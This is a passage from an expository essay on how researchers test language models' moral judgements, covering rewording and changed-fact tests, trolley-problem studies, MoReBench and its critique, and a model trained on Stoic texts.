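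The simplest statistic is agreement, the share of reworded versions that get the same verdict as the original. If a tester writes four new versions of each of 50 cases, and the model gives the original verdict on 160 of the 200, agreement is 80% and the flip rate is 20%.

The rate at which a model's answers to the original and reworded cases match means little without a baseline. A model sometimes gives different answers to an identical prompt, so the tester has to ask the original question more than once to measure how often this happens. A biased model can also look consistent. If a model says "yes" 90% of the time regardless of the case, two of its answers will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time.

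Some researchers report the share of cases in which the model gives the same verdict on every version. This measure is much stricter, and more so with each added version. If each of 15 versions independently had an 80% chance of keeping the verdict, only about 3.5% of cases would keep it in all of them. Researchers also have to decide whether to count a refusal as a changed verdict or drop it, and that choice can affect the result more than anything else in the test.

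### The trolley problem in four wordings

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their overall consequences, usually favour saving the five in both. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before answering, gave far more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which doesn't do this. They concluded that reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

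The original prompt named the case without describing it. It began "You know the Trolley Problem", asked "Should I pull the lever?", and demanded a yes or no and the number of deaths. In March 2026, Himmelreich repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models released in 2024 and 2025 (*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, 2026). He sent each model the original prompts 1,000 times. Nine days later he sent four wordings of each dilemma 100 times: the original, one that asked for "No or Yes", one that described the case instead of naming it, and one that asked whether the act was "morally permissible". The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

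| Dilemma and model | Original | "No or Yes" | Case described | "Morally permissible" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini (reasoning) | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
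| Footbridge, o3 (reasoning) | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

Himmelreich concludes that GPT-4o leaned towards "yes" all along, and that refusals and indecision hid this before its "yes" answers jumped from 14% to 100%. Only 17% of its answers to the original trolley prompt were "no". It refused 21% of the time, and another 48% of its answers took no clear side, often because it apologised and then discussed the dilemma at length. Reasoning therefore made the models more decisive on the trolley problem without making them more utilitarian.

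He is probably right about most of the change, since unclear answers and refusals account for 69 of the 86 missing points. The other 17 were plain "no" answers, which also vanished when he described the case instead of naming it. His explanation of the refusals also seems incomplete. He blames "Should I", which sounds like a request for personal advice, but GPT-4o always said yes when the prompt described the case and kept that question. The "permissible" version named the case and got 99%, so GPT-4o avoided the question only when the prompt both named the case and asked for advice.

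These results don't look much like recall. If GPT-4o were retrieving a stored verdict, its answers should be most consistent when the prompt names the case, but that is where they were least consistent. However, a full description of the trolley problem is also very familiar text, so the described version hardly tests what happens when the text is unfamiliar.

The footbridge results show the effect of refusals more clearly. On the original prompt, o3-mini refused 86% of the time and o3 55%. When Himmelreich changed only "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", refusals fell to 52% and 28%. Nearly all the difference went to "no", which rose from 12% to 46% for o3-mini and from 40% to 66% for o3. Both models appear firmly against pushing in both wordings if only clear answers are counted, and the large flip appears only when refusals are counted as a separate verdict.

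Part of the original finding still holds. When the prompt described the case, the reasoning models accepted pushing the man 71% and 43% of the time, and the other two models never did. GPT-4o mini's 92% on the "permissible" wording is hard to interpret. The figure might reflect a distinction between permissible and advisable, but the model also answered "yes" to the trolley problem when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

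Answers also varied by date. On the original trolley prompt, the same version of GPT-4o answered "yes" 30.3% of the time on 5 March and 14% on 14 March. The gap is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed a safety filter outside the model, but he had not recorded the code that identifies the system's configuration. A tester who tries the old wording one week and the new wording the next could mistake such drift for an effect of wording. Mixing both wordings in one session avoids this problem.

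### Other reasons an answer changes

Models can also favour an option for its label or position. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg used dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, in which the model chooses who dies. They put each dilemma in sixteen formats that differed only in details such as labels, order and punctuation. Renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed 20% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B and 53% of those from the older and much smaller Llama 2 7B. One format changed 97% of Llama 2 7B's answers, because the model had mostly chosen "Case 1" before and now always chose "(B)".

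A bias toward one answer option can look like a moral view. Oh and Demberg re-examined an earlier study and found that choosing "Case 1" spared pets over humans about three times as often as choosing "Case 2". A model that always chose "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to prefer pets.

Only 12.6% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers stayed the same across all sixteen formats. Each new format matched the original answer about 79% of the time, so if the changes had been independent, only about 3% of answers would have stayed the same throughout. The model's answers must therefore be much more stable on some dilemmas than on others. When one option killed nobody, the model chose it 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letters, so it could follow the instructions. Oh and Demberg conclude that these models can't reason about complex moral dilemmas. Another possible explanation, which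 like theirs doesn't involve a stored verdict, is that the model had no strong preference between two bad outcomes and the label decided its answer.

In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) asked whether diverting the trolley was moral, then whether the model would divert it, and then posed the same choice in a plane-crash scenario. The table shows the percentage of answers in favour of acting for six of their models.

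| Model | Moral to divert? | Divert the trolley? | Plane crash version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 100 | 75.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100 | 100 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Aya-23 35B | 2.8 | 30.4 | 100 |

GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B became less confident when a plane replaced the trolley, as one would expect if they relied on memory of the familiar case. But Aya-23 35B became more confident, and Qwen 2.5 7B's confidence changed only between the two trolley questions. The plane case isn't entirely new either, because Philippa Foot's 1967 essay, which introduced the trolley problem, also discusses a pilot steering a crashing plane towards a less populated area. One dilemma in three wordings isn't enough to show how much the models relied on memory.

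Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, kept the wording of each case and added a short, irrelevant story before it, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. They tested GPT-4.1 and three open models with only three or four billion weights each. In dilemmas with no clear answer, the stories changed the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. Where one action was clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing it by 30 points.

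Much of that drop may have come from the added text itself rather than its unpleasantness. Across the models, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the right action by at most 9 points compared with neutral ones. The effects were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1, and Shaw and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for larger models. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

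The best evidence that rewording can change a model's verdict even when it hasn't memorised the case comes from cases the models had probably never seen. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The posts dated from January to March 2025, to limit overlap with the training data of the models tested, which were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about the same as the rate without any edit (8.3%). Retelling the post from another point of view, without the forum's jargon, flipped 24.3%.

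GPT-4.1 gave conflicting verdicts on the same text in only 3.9% of cases, but trivial edits flipped 7.3% of its verdicts, so they had a small effect. The form of the request mattered at least as much as the story. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 23% of verdicts, and removing the fixed list of verdicts changed 55%. Reasoning models were not much more stable, and 19.4% of their verdicts flipped in a similar test. Failure to recall a memorised verdict can't explain flips on posts a model has never read, so most of these flips must have had another cause.

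Newer models appear more consistent when cases are reworded, though the evidence is limited. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on ten pairs of reworded scenarios. Every model gave the same verdict on at least nine of the ten pairs, with or without extended reasoning. With only ten pairs, the true rates of agreement could differ from the measured ones by some 20 percentage points.

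*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) splits a model's leaning towards "yes" or "no" into components that are each zero when there is no bias. With reasoning switched off, one component for Claude Opus 5 was about 0.32 in size, and at the maximum setting three components were within 0.03 of zero. Claude Sonnet 5 still had a component of 0.32 at its low reasoning setting. Testers therefore can't assume that a recent model is free of these biases, and they have to report its reasoning setting along with its name.

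### Famous cases against obscure ones

Option bias, refusals and sensitivity to framing should also affect answers about obscure cases. A better design therefore applies the same rewordings to famous cases and to obscure ones with the same moral structure. As with the famous and obscure passages of Epictetus, if agreement falls more for the famous cases, fame is a likely reason.

A tester might match the sheep case with a little-known story about a daughter who tells an inspector that her mother sells short measures of rice. Both stories have a child, a parent, a minor dishonesty and an official. The tester would give both stories new names and a modern setting, and swap the options in each.

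*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses a procedure that could help with the matching. A model extracted dilemmas from four classical works and wrote each one as logical statements describing a situation and two duties. A program then checked whether the situation was compatible with each duty separately but not with both together. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. If two stories pass, each is a real conflict of duty, though one may still be much harder than the other.

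Here is how the comparison would work, with invented numbers.

| Invented figures | Same wording asked twice | Original against reworded | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous cases | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Obscure cases | 82% | 79% | 3 points |

Rewording reduced stability by 15 points on the famous cases (from 95 to 80) and by 3 points on the obscure ones (from 82 to 79), so 12 points of the drop are specific to fame. Someone who tested only famous cases would have attributed all 15 points to memory. After rewording, the famous cases are about as unstable as the obscure ones, as one would expect if the model had a ready answer to the familiar wording and could no longer use it.

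If the four percentages are treated as independent, the 12-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points with 200 cases of each kind, giving a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 22 points. With 50 cases of each kind, the interval is about −8 to 32 points, which includes zero. This is a practical problem because there may be only a few dozen moral cases as famous as the trolley problem. Writing more versions of each case helps less than finding more cases, since a model's answers to versions of the same case tend to flip together.

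Well-known cases might also be clearer than obscure ones, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts on clear cases flip less often. When they edited the stories, verdicts that blamed the other party flipped 9% of the time, against 54% for verdicts that blamed nobody. The tester should therefore also match cases on how far people agree about them. Post-training can also change how a model responds to famous cases. If a developer had taught a model to be wary of trolley questions, the resulting refusals would count towards the 12 points and could be mistaken for memory. Reporting refusals separately would reveal this.

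None of the rewording studies described here made this comparison. Their flip rates help readers judge how far to trust a model's moral verdicts, but they don't show how much of the instability comes from recall.

### Answers that stay the same

Giving the same answer when a case is reworded doesn't show that a model is reasoning, because it can repeat a stored conclusion under either wording. A model that had stored only the advice to let go of what we can't control could give it to someone who had lost a promotion, failed an exam or had a flight cancelled, and would do very well on a rewording test.

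In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers stayed stable when they should have changed. They took 30 short scenarios from published psychology studies and edited each to change its meaning while keeping most of its words. For example, they changed a scenario in which a man cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" so that he did it "to shave him". They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the edited versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models.

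In the beard scenario, the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o mini's went from −3.9 to −3.82. When a campaign to free "wrongfully" convicted prisoners became one to free "rightfully" convicted prisoners, the human average fell from 2.6 to −1.35, but GPT-4o mini's rating barely changed (3.86 to 3.81). This table covers all 30 scenarios.

| Rater | Correlation between original and edited ratings | Average change in rating |
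| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur (Llama trained further on human responses) | 0.83 | 1.25 |

On the original scenarios, all four models' ratings had correlations of at least 0.97 with the human ratings. GPT-4o mini's correlation of 0.99 would have looked excellent if the edits had been harmless rewordings. The contrast with humans is weaker for Llama and Centaur, whose correlations did not differ significantly from the human one after correction for multiple comparisons.

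Schröder and colleagues take this as evidence that models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. The result is consistent with recall, since the original scenarios may well have been in the training data, but also with careless reading. Some of the edits are bizarre, such as rescuing "a tree from an injured kitten", and a model might treat them as typos even though it was told they were not. People also disagreed more about most of the edited scenarios. Without a matched set of unpublished scenarios edited in the same way, we can't tell whether GPT-4o mini recalled the original scenario, in which a man shamed an elder, or misread the edited one, in which he shaved him.

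## Changing the facts and writing new cases

Schröder and colleagues made some bizarre edits, but others were ordinary changes of fact. In one scenario, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. In the edited version, which no reader would mistake for a typing error, the person pays off debts before buying food for their children. The average human rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o mini's rose slightly, from 3.7 to 3.81.

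In a changed-fact test, the tester alters a morally relevant fact, leaves the rest of the case alone, and checks whether the answer changes. This catches a model that always repeats a stored verdict, which a rewording test can't do. But a model could pass by changing its answer after every edit, so testers need both tests.

### Scoring both kinds of edit

Let h be the share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes, and f the share of irrelevant edits after which it changes. A simple combined score is h − f. A model that always gives the same verdict scores 0 − 0 = 0, and a model that picks one of two verdicts by tossing a coin scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A model that changes its verdict after 70% of relevant edits and 10% of irrelevant ones scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

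The relevant and irrelevant edits should change about the same amount of text. If the relevant edits rewrote whole paragraphs and the irrelevant ones swapped a word, h might exceed f just because more of the text had changed. To keep their irrelevant edits small, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva told the model that wrote them to change exactly one detail, alter no more than 10% of the text, and leave relationships, intentions and outcomes alone.

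A relevant fact can also strengthen or weaken the argument for a verdict without changing the verdict. A tester can detect this by giving the model each version many times and comparing how often each verdict comes up.

### The sheep case, one fact at a time

Suppose a man keeps a stray sheep that wandered into his yard. An official asks the man's son whether he knows where the sheep is. The model's answer is that the son should keep quiet, because a son owes his father loyalty. The tester then changes one fact at a time.

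| Change | What should happen to the answer | What would point to recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The father has killed the neighbour | The case for reporting becomes much stronger | The same advice for the same reasons, with no mention of the dead man |
| The man is a stranger to the witness | The reason for silence disappears | Advice to keep quiet, or any appeal to what sons owe fathers |
| The official asks on a Thursday, not a Tuesday | Nothing | Nothing (a changed verdict would suggest instability) |
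| The penalty for keeping the sheep is death | The case for silence becomes stronger | The same advice, with no mention of the penalty |
| An innocent man is in jail for the theft | The case for reporting becomes stronger | The same advice, with no mention of the prisoner |

The version in which the witness has never met the thief is the most revealing. Confucius's verdict depends on the tie between father and son, so it doesn't apply here. A model that still mentions filial piety is probably recalling the original story.

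The killing version has two weaknesses as a test. Someone may sincerely believe that a son should never inform on his father, whatever the crime. The *Mencius*, which records the teachings of a fourth-century BCE Confucian, also contains a very similar case. A questioner asks what the sage-king Shun would do if his father killed a man, and Mencius answers that Shun would not stop the judge from arresting him, but would give up the throne and flee with his father on his back. A model might therefore handle this version by recalling the *Mencius*.

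The edits also have to include changes that favor each side. If the model first answered that the son should report his father, making the crime worse can't change that answer, but making it punishable by death might.

A model that gives the same answer after the facts change may have missed the edit, so the unchanged answer doesn't prove recall. The tester can check by asking, in a separate conversation, who kept the sheep. If the model correctly says a stranger did, but still advises silence out of loyalty to a father, it probably didn't misread the case. Passing the test doesn't prove that the model worked out its answers independently, since it could get every row of the table right by applying a learned pattern of weighing family loyalty against the seriousness of an offence.

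In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes a test that changes a fact by degrees. He and two colleagues wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement in which the feature that matters grows steadily. Models had to choose between each version and 30 other statements, twenty times per pair. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose each version at least as often as the one below it on the ladder.

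In a sheep ladder, the father might keep a lamb, then a sheep, then ten sheep, then the whole flock, and the model should never become more willing to advise silence as the theft grows. When the researchers used the models to check the ladders, the models' judgements matched the expected order about 97% of the time. In the choices against other statements, the best models scored between 70% and 80%, and GLM 4.5 Base, which has had no post-training, scored 10%. (Lazar describes the score as the share of violations, but his comparison only makes sense if it is the share of cases without one.) So a model can judge one version to be worse than another and still not choose accordingly.

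### A case that only looks like incest

Changing a famous case leaves most of its original text in place. Haas and colleagues argue for using new cases as well in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*. They propose adversarial tests, designed so that imitation produces the wrong answer, and confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence that a model responds to the right considerations.

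Contamination is one reason to write new questions. Another, Joshua May told UAB Reporter, is that psychologists designed the published questions to expose human biases and errors, which models may not share.

The best-known example in the article concerns sperm donation. UAB Reporter describes it only as a case of artificial insemination in which a father becomes "his own half-brother". That is literally impossible, so presumably a man donates sperm to help his son and daughter-in-law have a child, and the son would then be raising his own half-brother.

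Most writing about a man fathering a child with his son's wife is about incest or adultery, so a model that judges by resemblance will tend to condemn the sperm donation. But the usual objections to incest don't apply. Nobody has sex with a relative, nobody abuses a position of trust, and the donor and the mother aren't related by blood, so the child faces no added genetic risk. A competent answer could still raise other concerns, such as what to tell the child or whether the couple felt pressure to accept.

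A single case like this can't separate competence from general tolerance, because a model that post-training has made reluctant to criticise unusual families would also approve of the donation. The tester therefore needs a second case with the same family and the same child, in which the man and his son's wife conceive the child through an affair and hide it from the son. A model that judges by resemblance condemns both, an indiscriminately tolerant one accepts both, and a competent one accepts only the donation. *Moral evaluations*, a set of notes for a Stanford class, illustrates the idea with two chess positions that differ by one pawn, which changes the tactics.

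Haas and colleagues want testers to swap relevant and irrelevant details into each question, which amounts to a changed-fact test on a larger scale. They also want testers to vary the format, because earlier research found that models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it asked for a brief open answer or offered multiple-choice options.

Adversarial cases become less reliable as tests after they are published. The sperm-donation case and an explanation of the right answer have been in print since February 2026, so a model trained since then may have stored both. Anyone who runs the programme will have to keep writing new cases and keep some of them secret.

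### Finding the facts that matter

In all these tests, the tester has already picked out the facts that matter. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that this removes much of what the model would otherwise have to work out. Test writers cut the background, use verbs like "steal" and "lie" that make the moral issue obvious, and end with a question that sets up a dilemma. Readers also assume that the remaining details matter.

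Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five tasks. Given a case, a model had to identify the morally relevant features, assign them weights totalling 100, explain why each one mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help.

The researchers ran two experiments with twelve cases each. The first used published cases, including the Heinz dilemma, a well-known case in moral psychology about a man who can't afford the drug that could save his dying wife. The second used unpublished cases, which the researchers had stripped of loaded language and padded with irrelevant detail. In one, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. The text mentions the warm weather, the sound of a train, and Ethan's height and sexuality. It also mentions, without using the word "neglect", that the three children are thin, wear clothes with holes in them,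 and try to hug him.

Six models and 22 members of the public answered the cases in each experiment, and professional philosophers also answered the second set. Nearly 600 people per experiment then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how many of the six models differed significantly from the public.

| Task | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
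| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify relevant features | 4 better | 3 worse |
| Weight them | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Give reasons | 1 better | No difference |
| Reach a conclusion | 1 better | No difference |
| Say what else to find out | 4 better | 1 better |

The differences are smaller than the table might suggest. Kilov and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength β, so that the probability of A beating B is 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)). They set the public's strength at zero. On identifying features, GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 on the published cases, so judges preferred its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest model on the new cases, had a β of −0.35, so judges preferred its answer about 41% of the time. With thirty comparisons in each experiment, one or two would look significant by chance.

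To represent the public, the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case, but they used each model's first answer. This makes the models look worse in both experiments, so it can't explain why the models fell behind in the second. The philosophers did no better than the public on any task.

The second experiment's main weakness as a test of recall is that it changed two things at once, either of which could have caused the drop. The cases were full of distractions, and they were also new, so the models couldn't have stored any discussion of them.

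*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, looked at distraction separately. It introduced MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 newly generated cases. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case, first on its own and then with a short emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history added.

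The researchers compared the lists using an embedding model, which converts texts into numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The lists for clean and noisy versions of the same case had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, out of a maximum of 1. Lists for unrelated cases scored 0.57 to 0.69. Noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a tiny model included as a check, did much worse, with several scores at or below the level for unrelated cases.

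This suggests that noise alone no longer throws strong models off, at least when they use a lot of reasoning, as all eight did. We can't tell from this whether noise or novelty caused the drop in 2025, because the models are different. The standard is also low, because a model could leave out the one decisive feature of a case and still produce a list much closer to the original than to a list for an unrelated case. Comparing two lists for the same clean case would better show how much similarity to expect.

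MORPH-1K changes only irrelevant facts, not relevant ones, and notes that a model giving the same generic list every time would pass. Its result is compatible with the earlier finding by Shaw and colleagues that the same emotional stories shift verdicts. Shaw and colleagues tested different models and measured what the models chose rather than the considerations they listed, and a model can list the same considerations twice and still choose differently.

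### How rarely researchers run these tests

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. Of these, 66 (96%) used a fixed set of cases, which later models may have seen in training. Only one required models to pick out what mattered from raw information, and three tested whether models could identify when they needed more information.

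The survey doesn't count changed-fact tests separately. Most would fall among the 23 papers (33%) that examine moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out and weigh relevant features. Some of those papers only vary the scenario and see how the answer changes, which Snoswell and colleagues consider an indirect test. Far more papers, 52 (75%), checked verdicts against a reference answer, usually from people, and a model that has stored the usual answers would do well on that check.

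The survey doesn't cover work from 2026, and the number of papers was doubling about every 14 months, so these shares may have changed.

### Grading the analysis instead of the verdict

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, took a different approach and graded the considerations in a model's analysis, whatever conclusion it reached. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, with at least twenty for each. In about 59% of the scenarios the model advises a person, and in the rest an AI system has to act on its own. (A companion set of 150 cases tests named ethical theories.)

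Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically harmful. A separate model, GPT-oss-120b, reads the response and decides whether it meets each criterion. As the paper describes the scale, a perfect response scores 100 and the worst possible one scores 0, which amounts to

score = 100 × (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) / total weight

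where all weights count as positive numbers. An invented set for the sheep case might give +3 for recognising the father's claim to loyalty, +2 for considering the neighbour's loss, +1 for suggesting that the son persuade his father to return the sheep, and −3 for advising the son to lie under oath. A response that meets the first and third criteria and doesn't advise lying scores 100 × (3 + 1 + 3) / 9, or about 78.

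Chiu and colleagues mainly graded the written reasoning, or "thinking traces", of reasoning models. The table shows the percentage of criteria that 14 models satisfied in 500 of the scenarios.

| What the criteria cover | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7 | 32.1 | 69.1 |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6 | 32.1 | 71.0 |
| Justifying trade-offs between considerations | 47.9 | 26.9 | 65.1 |
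| Helping to resolve the dilemma | 50.1 | 27.0 | 71.1 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1 | 72.0 | 85.5 |

The averages in the paper's text are somewhat lower, including 41.5% for trade-offs, but the individual scores average 47.9%. Scores barely correlated with results on well-known tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Larger models didn't reliably beat smaller ones from the same company, perhaps because smaller models write out more of their steps and so meet more criteria.

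Some of these differences probably arise because companies usually show outsiders only a summary of a closed model's "thinking trace". Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score for trade-offs, but it came first, with 75%, when other researchers later graded the final answers of 13 models against the same criteria.

The criteria seem fair to different conclusions. For 30 of the cases, Chiu and colleagues asked one group of experts to write a high-quality analysis and another group to write one for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, with no significant difference.

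### The reply from Zhu and Lazar

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the scores of 60% to 75% came from an unfair comparison, because the philosophers wrote lists of criteria while the models wrote essays. An essay that follows one line of argument will leave things out. They therefore asked models to write criteria too, and had the same judge check how much of the philosophers' content appeared in the models' lists. The table shows the results for 100 cases.

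| Model | Human criteria captured by the model's list (%) | Score of the model's open answer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar also object to how the philosophers wrote MoReBench's criteria. The philosophers were instructed to list points that most good responses would include, but Zhu and Lazar judged 44% of the criteria too specific. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9% to 89.3%.

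The reply rules out the most pessimistic reading of MoReBench. If a model can list 89% of the points the philosophers thought relevant, lack of knowledge doesn't explain why its essay left any of them out. Contamination isn't a good explanation for the 89%. The newest models may have trained on the philosophers' criteria, since Chiu and colleagues published 500 of their cases, but the four small models came out before MoReBench and did nearly as well.

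However, the small models' success is also the main reason to doubt that the lists measure moral reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B captured more of the human criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its open answers scored 18 points lower. The lists therefore miss whatever makes the larger models' open answers better. They seem to measure knowledge of the considerations that people usually raise, which a model can acquire from text without being able to apply it. Zhu and Lazar partly accept this, writing that the lists demonstrate a model's knowledge but that organising it into a sound answer is a separate ability.

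A generic list might score well, because many dilemmas call for attention to everyone affected, long-term consequences, honesty and possible compromises. To measure this, a tester could have the judge compare the philosophers' criteria for one case with a model's list for another. If the mismatched list captured, say, 60% of the criteria, a score of 86% would be much less impressive.

Zhu and Lazar also found that the models' lists contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers' lists. But about four-fifths of the surplus was general advice on framing, practical judgement and acknowledging uncertainty. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more unique points than the models (917 against 878).

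The rewritten criteria have a similar problem. They are more general and therefore easier to meet, so higher scores were to be expected. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%, which makes differences in ability hard to detect.

Zhu and Lazar say that nobody has measured how well people do at the essay task. The expert analyses that Chiu and colleagues collected come close to such a measurement, but they cover only 30 cases and are about 500 words each. Their average scores of 0.53 and 0.55 are hard to compare with the models' scores because the formula printed in the paper runs from −1 to 1, not from 0 to 100. On the printed scale, the experts' averages would correspond to about 77%, slightly above the best models' essays, but on the 0 to 100 scale they would be well below those essays.

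A changed-fact test could measure more directly how a model weighs considerations. If the father in the sheep case is changed to a killer, the relevant considerations hardly change, still including the son's loyalty, the harm to the victim and the demands of the law, but their relative importance changes a great deal. The questionnaire that Kilov and colleagues used in 2025 already asks for weights that add up to 100, so a tester could give a model both versions of the case and compare the weights. If the model gave loyalty 50 points and the harm to the victim 20 in both, it could identify the relevant considerations but not judge how much each one matters.

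## Applying a named or invented ethical doctrine

A user who asks what a Stoic or a Confucian would do has already chosen the principles, so the model only has to work out what they imply, not whether they are right. This makes wrong answers easier to identify.

### Voice, doctrine and application

A model might imitate how the Stoics wrote, state what they believed, or work out what their beliefs imply for a case they never discussed. These are separate abilities, and a fluent answer can hide that a model lacks the third. In an invented example, a nurse notices that her hospital's new software rounds some doses up. Her manager tells her to drop the matter, and she asks a model what a Stoic would advise. It replies: "Your manager's opinion was never yours to command, my friend. Only your own choices are good or evil. Guard them, and let the rest be nothing to you."

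The answer sounds like Epictetus and states his theory of value correctly, but it wrongly concludes that the nurse should stay quiet. Speaking up again is her own choice, so it is within her power. Epictetus also held that how we use externals is not indifferent, and her job makes her partly responsible for one of them, the patients' health. Under his doctrine, she should report the fault to someone else, without making her peace of mind depend on whether anyone listens.

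When a model applies Epictetus's doctrine to dosing software, it can take his voice and the doctrine from stored text, but it can't take the application from him because he never wrote about the subject.

### Training a model to sound like a philosopher

Khan, Thogarrati and Zhang (2026), in *StoicLLM*, trained two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, on up to 300 passages from Seneca's letters and the works of Epictetus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a question for each passage to answer, and the untrained small models wrote rival answers to the same questions. Training then made the authentic passage more probable and the rival less so. One of the two training methods, ORPO, minimises

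prediction error on the passage − λ log σ(log [odds(passage) / odds(rival)])

where the odds are p/(1−p), σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much the comparison counts. If the model gives both answers equal odds, the comparison adds about 0.69λ to the total. If the passage has ten times the odds of its rival, it adds only about 0.10λ. Nothing here rewards applying the doctrine to a new case. Seneca differs from a modern chatbot in style at least as much as in content, so a model can reduce this total a good deal by learning to write like him.

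Khan and colleagues then told the models to be Stoic philosophers and asked them 100 questions about modern life. Three larger models scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six points of doctrine and two of voice. The table gives the overall score, out of 40, and five of the eight separate scores. "Examples" means the prompt included sample answers, and "trained" refers to the best version of each model trained on 300 passages.

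| Model | Overall | Governing one's own judgements | Indifference to externals | Duty to humanity | Stoic vocabulary | Style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, untrained | 27.8 | 4.36 | 3.57 | 1.78 | 3.93 | 3.63 |
| Qwen3, trained | 30.9 | 4.76 | 3.92 | 2.19 | 4.69 | 3.88 |
| Qwen3, examples | 32.2 | 4.89 | 4.72 | 1.82 | 4.85 | 4.25 |
| Llama, untrained | 17.7 | 3.07 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.17 | 2.45 |
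| Llama, trained | 25.1 | 4.03 | 3.70 | 1.39 | 3.31 | 3.47 |
| Llama, examples | 26.1 | 4.14 | 3.78 | 1.59 | 4.19 | 3.50 |

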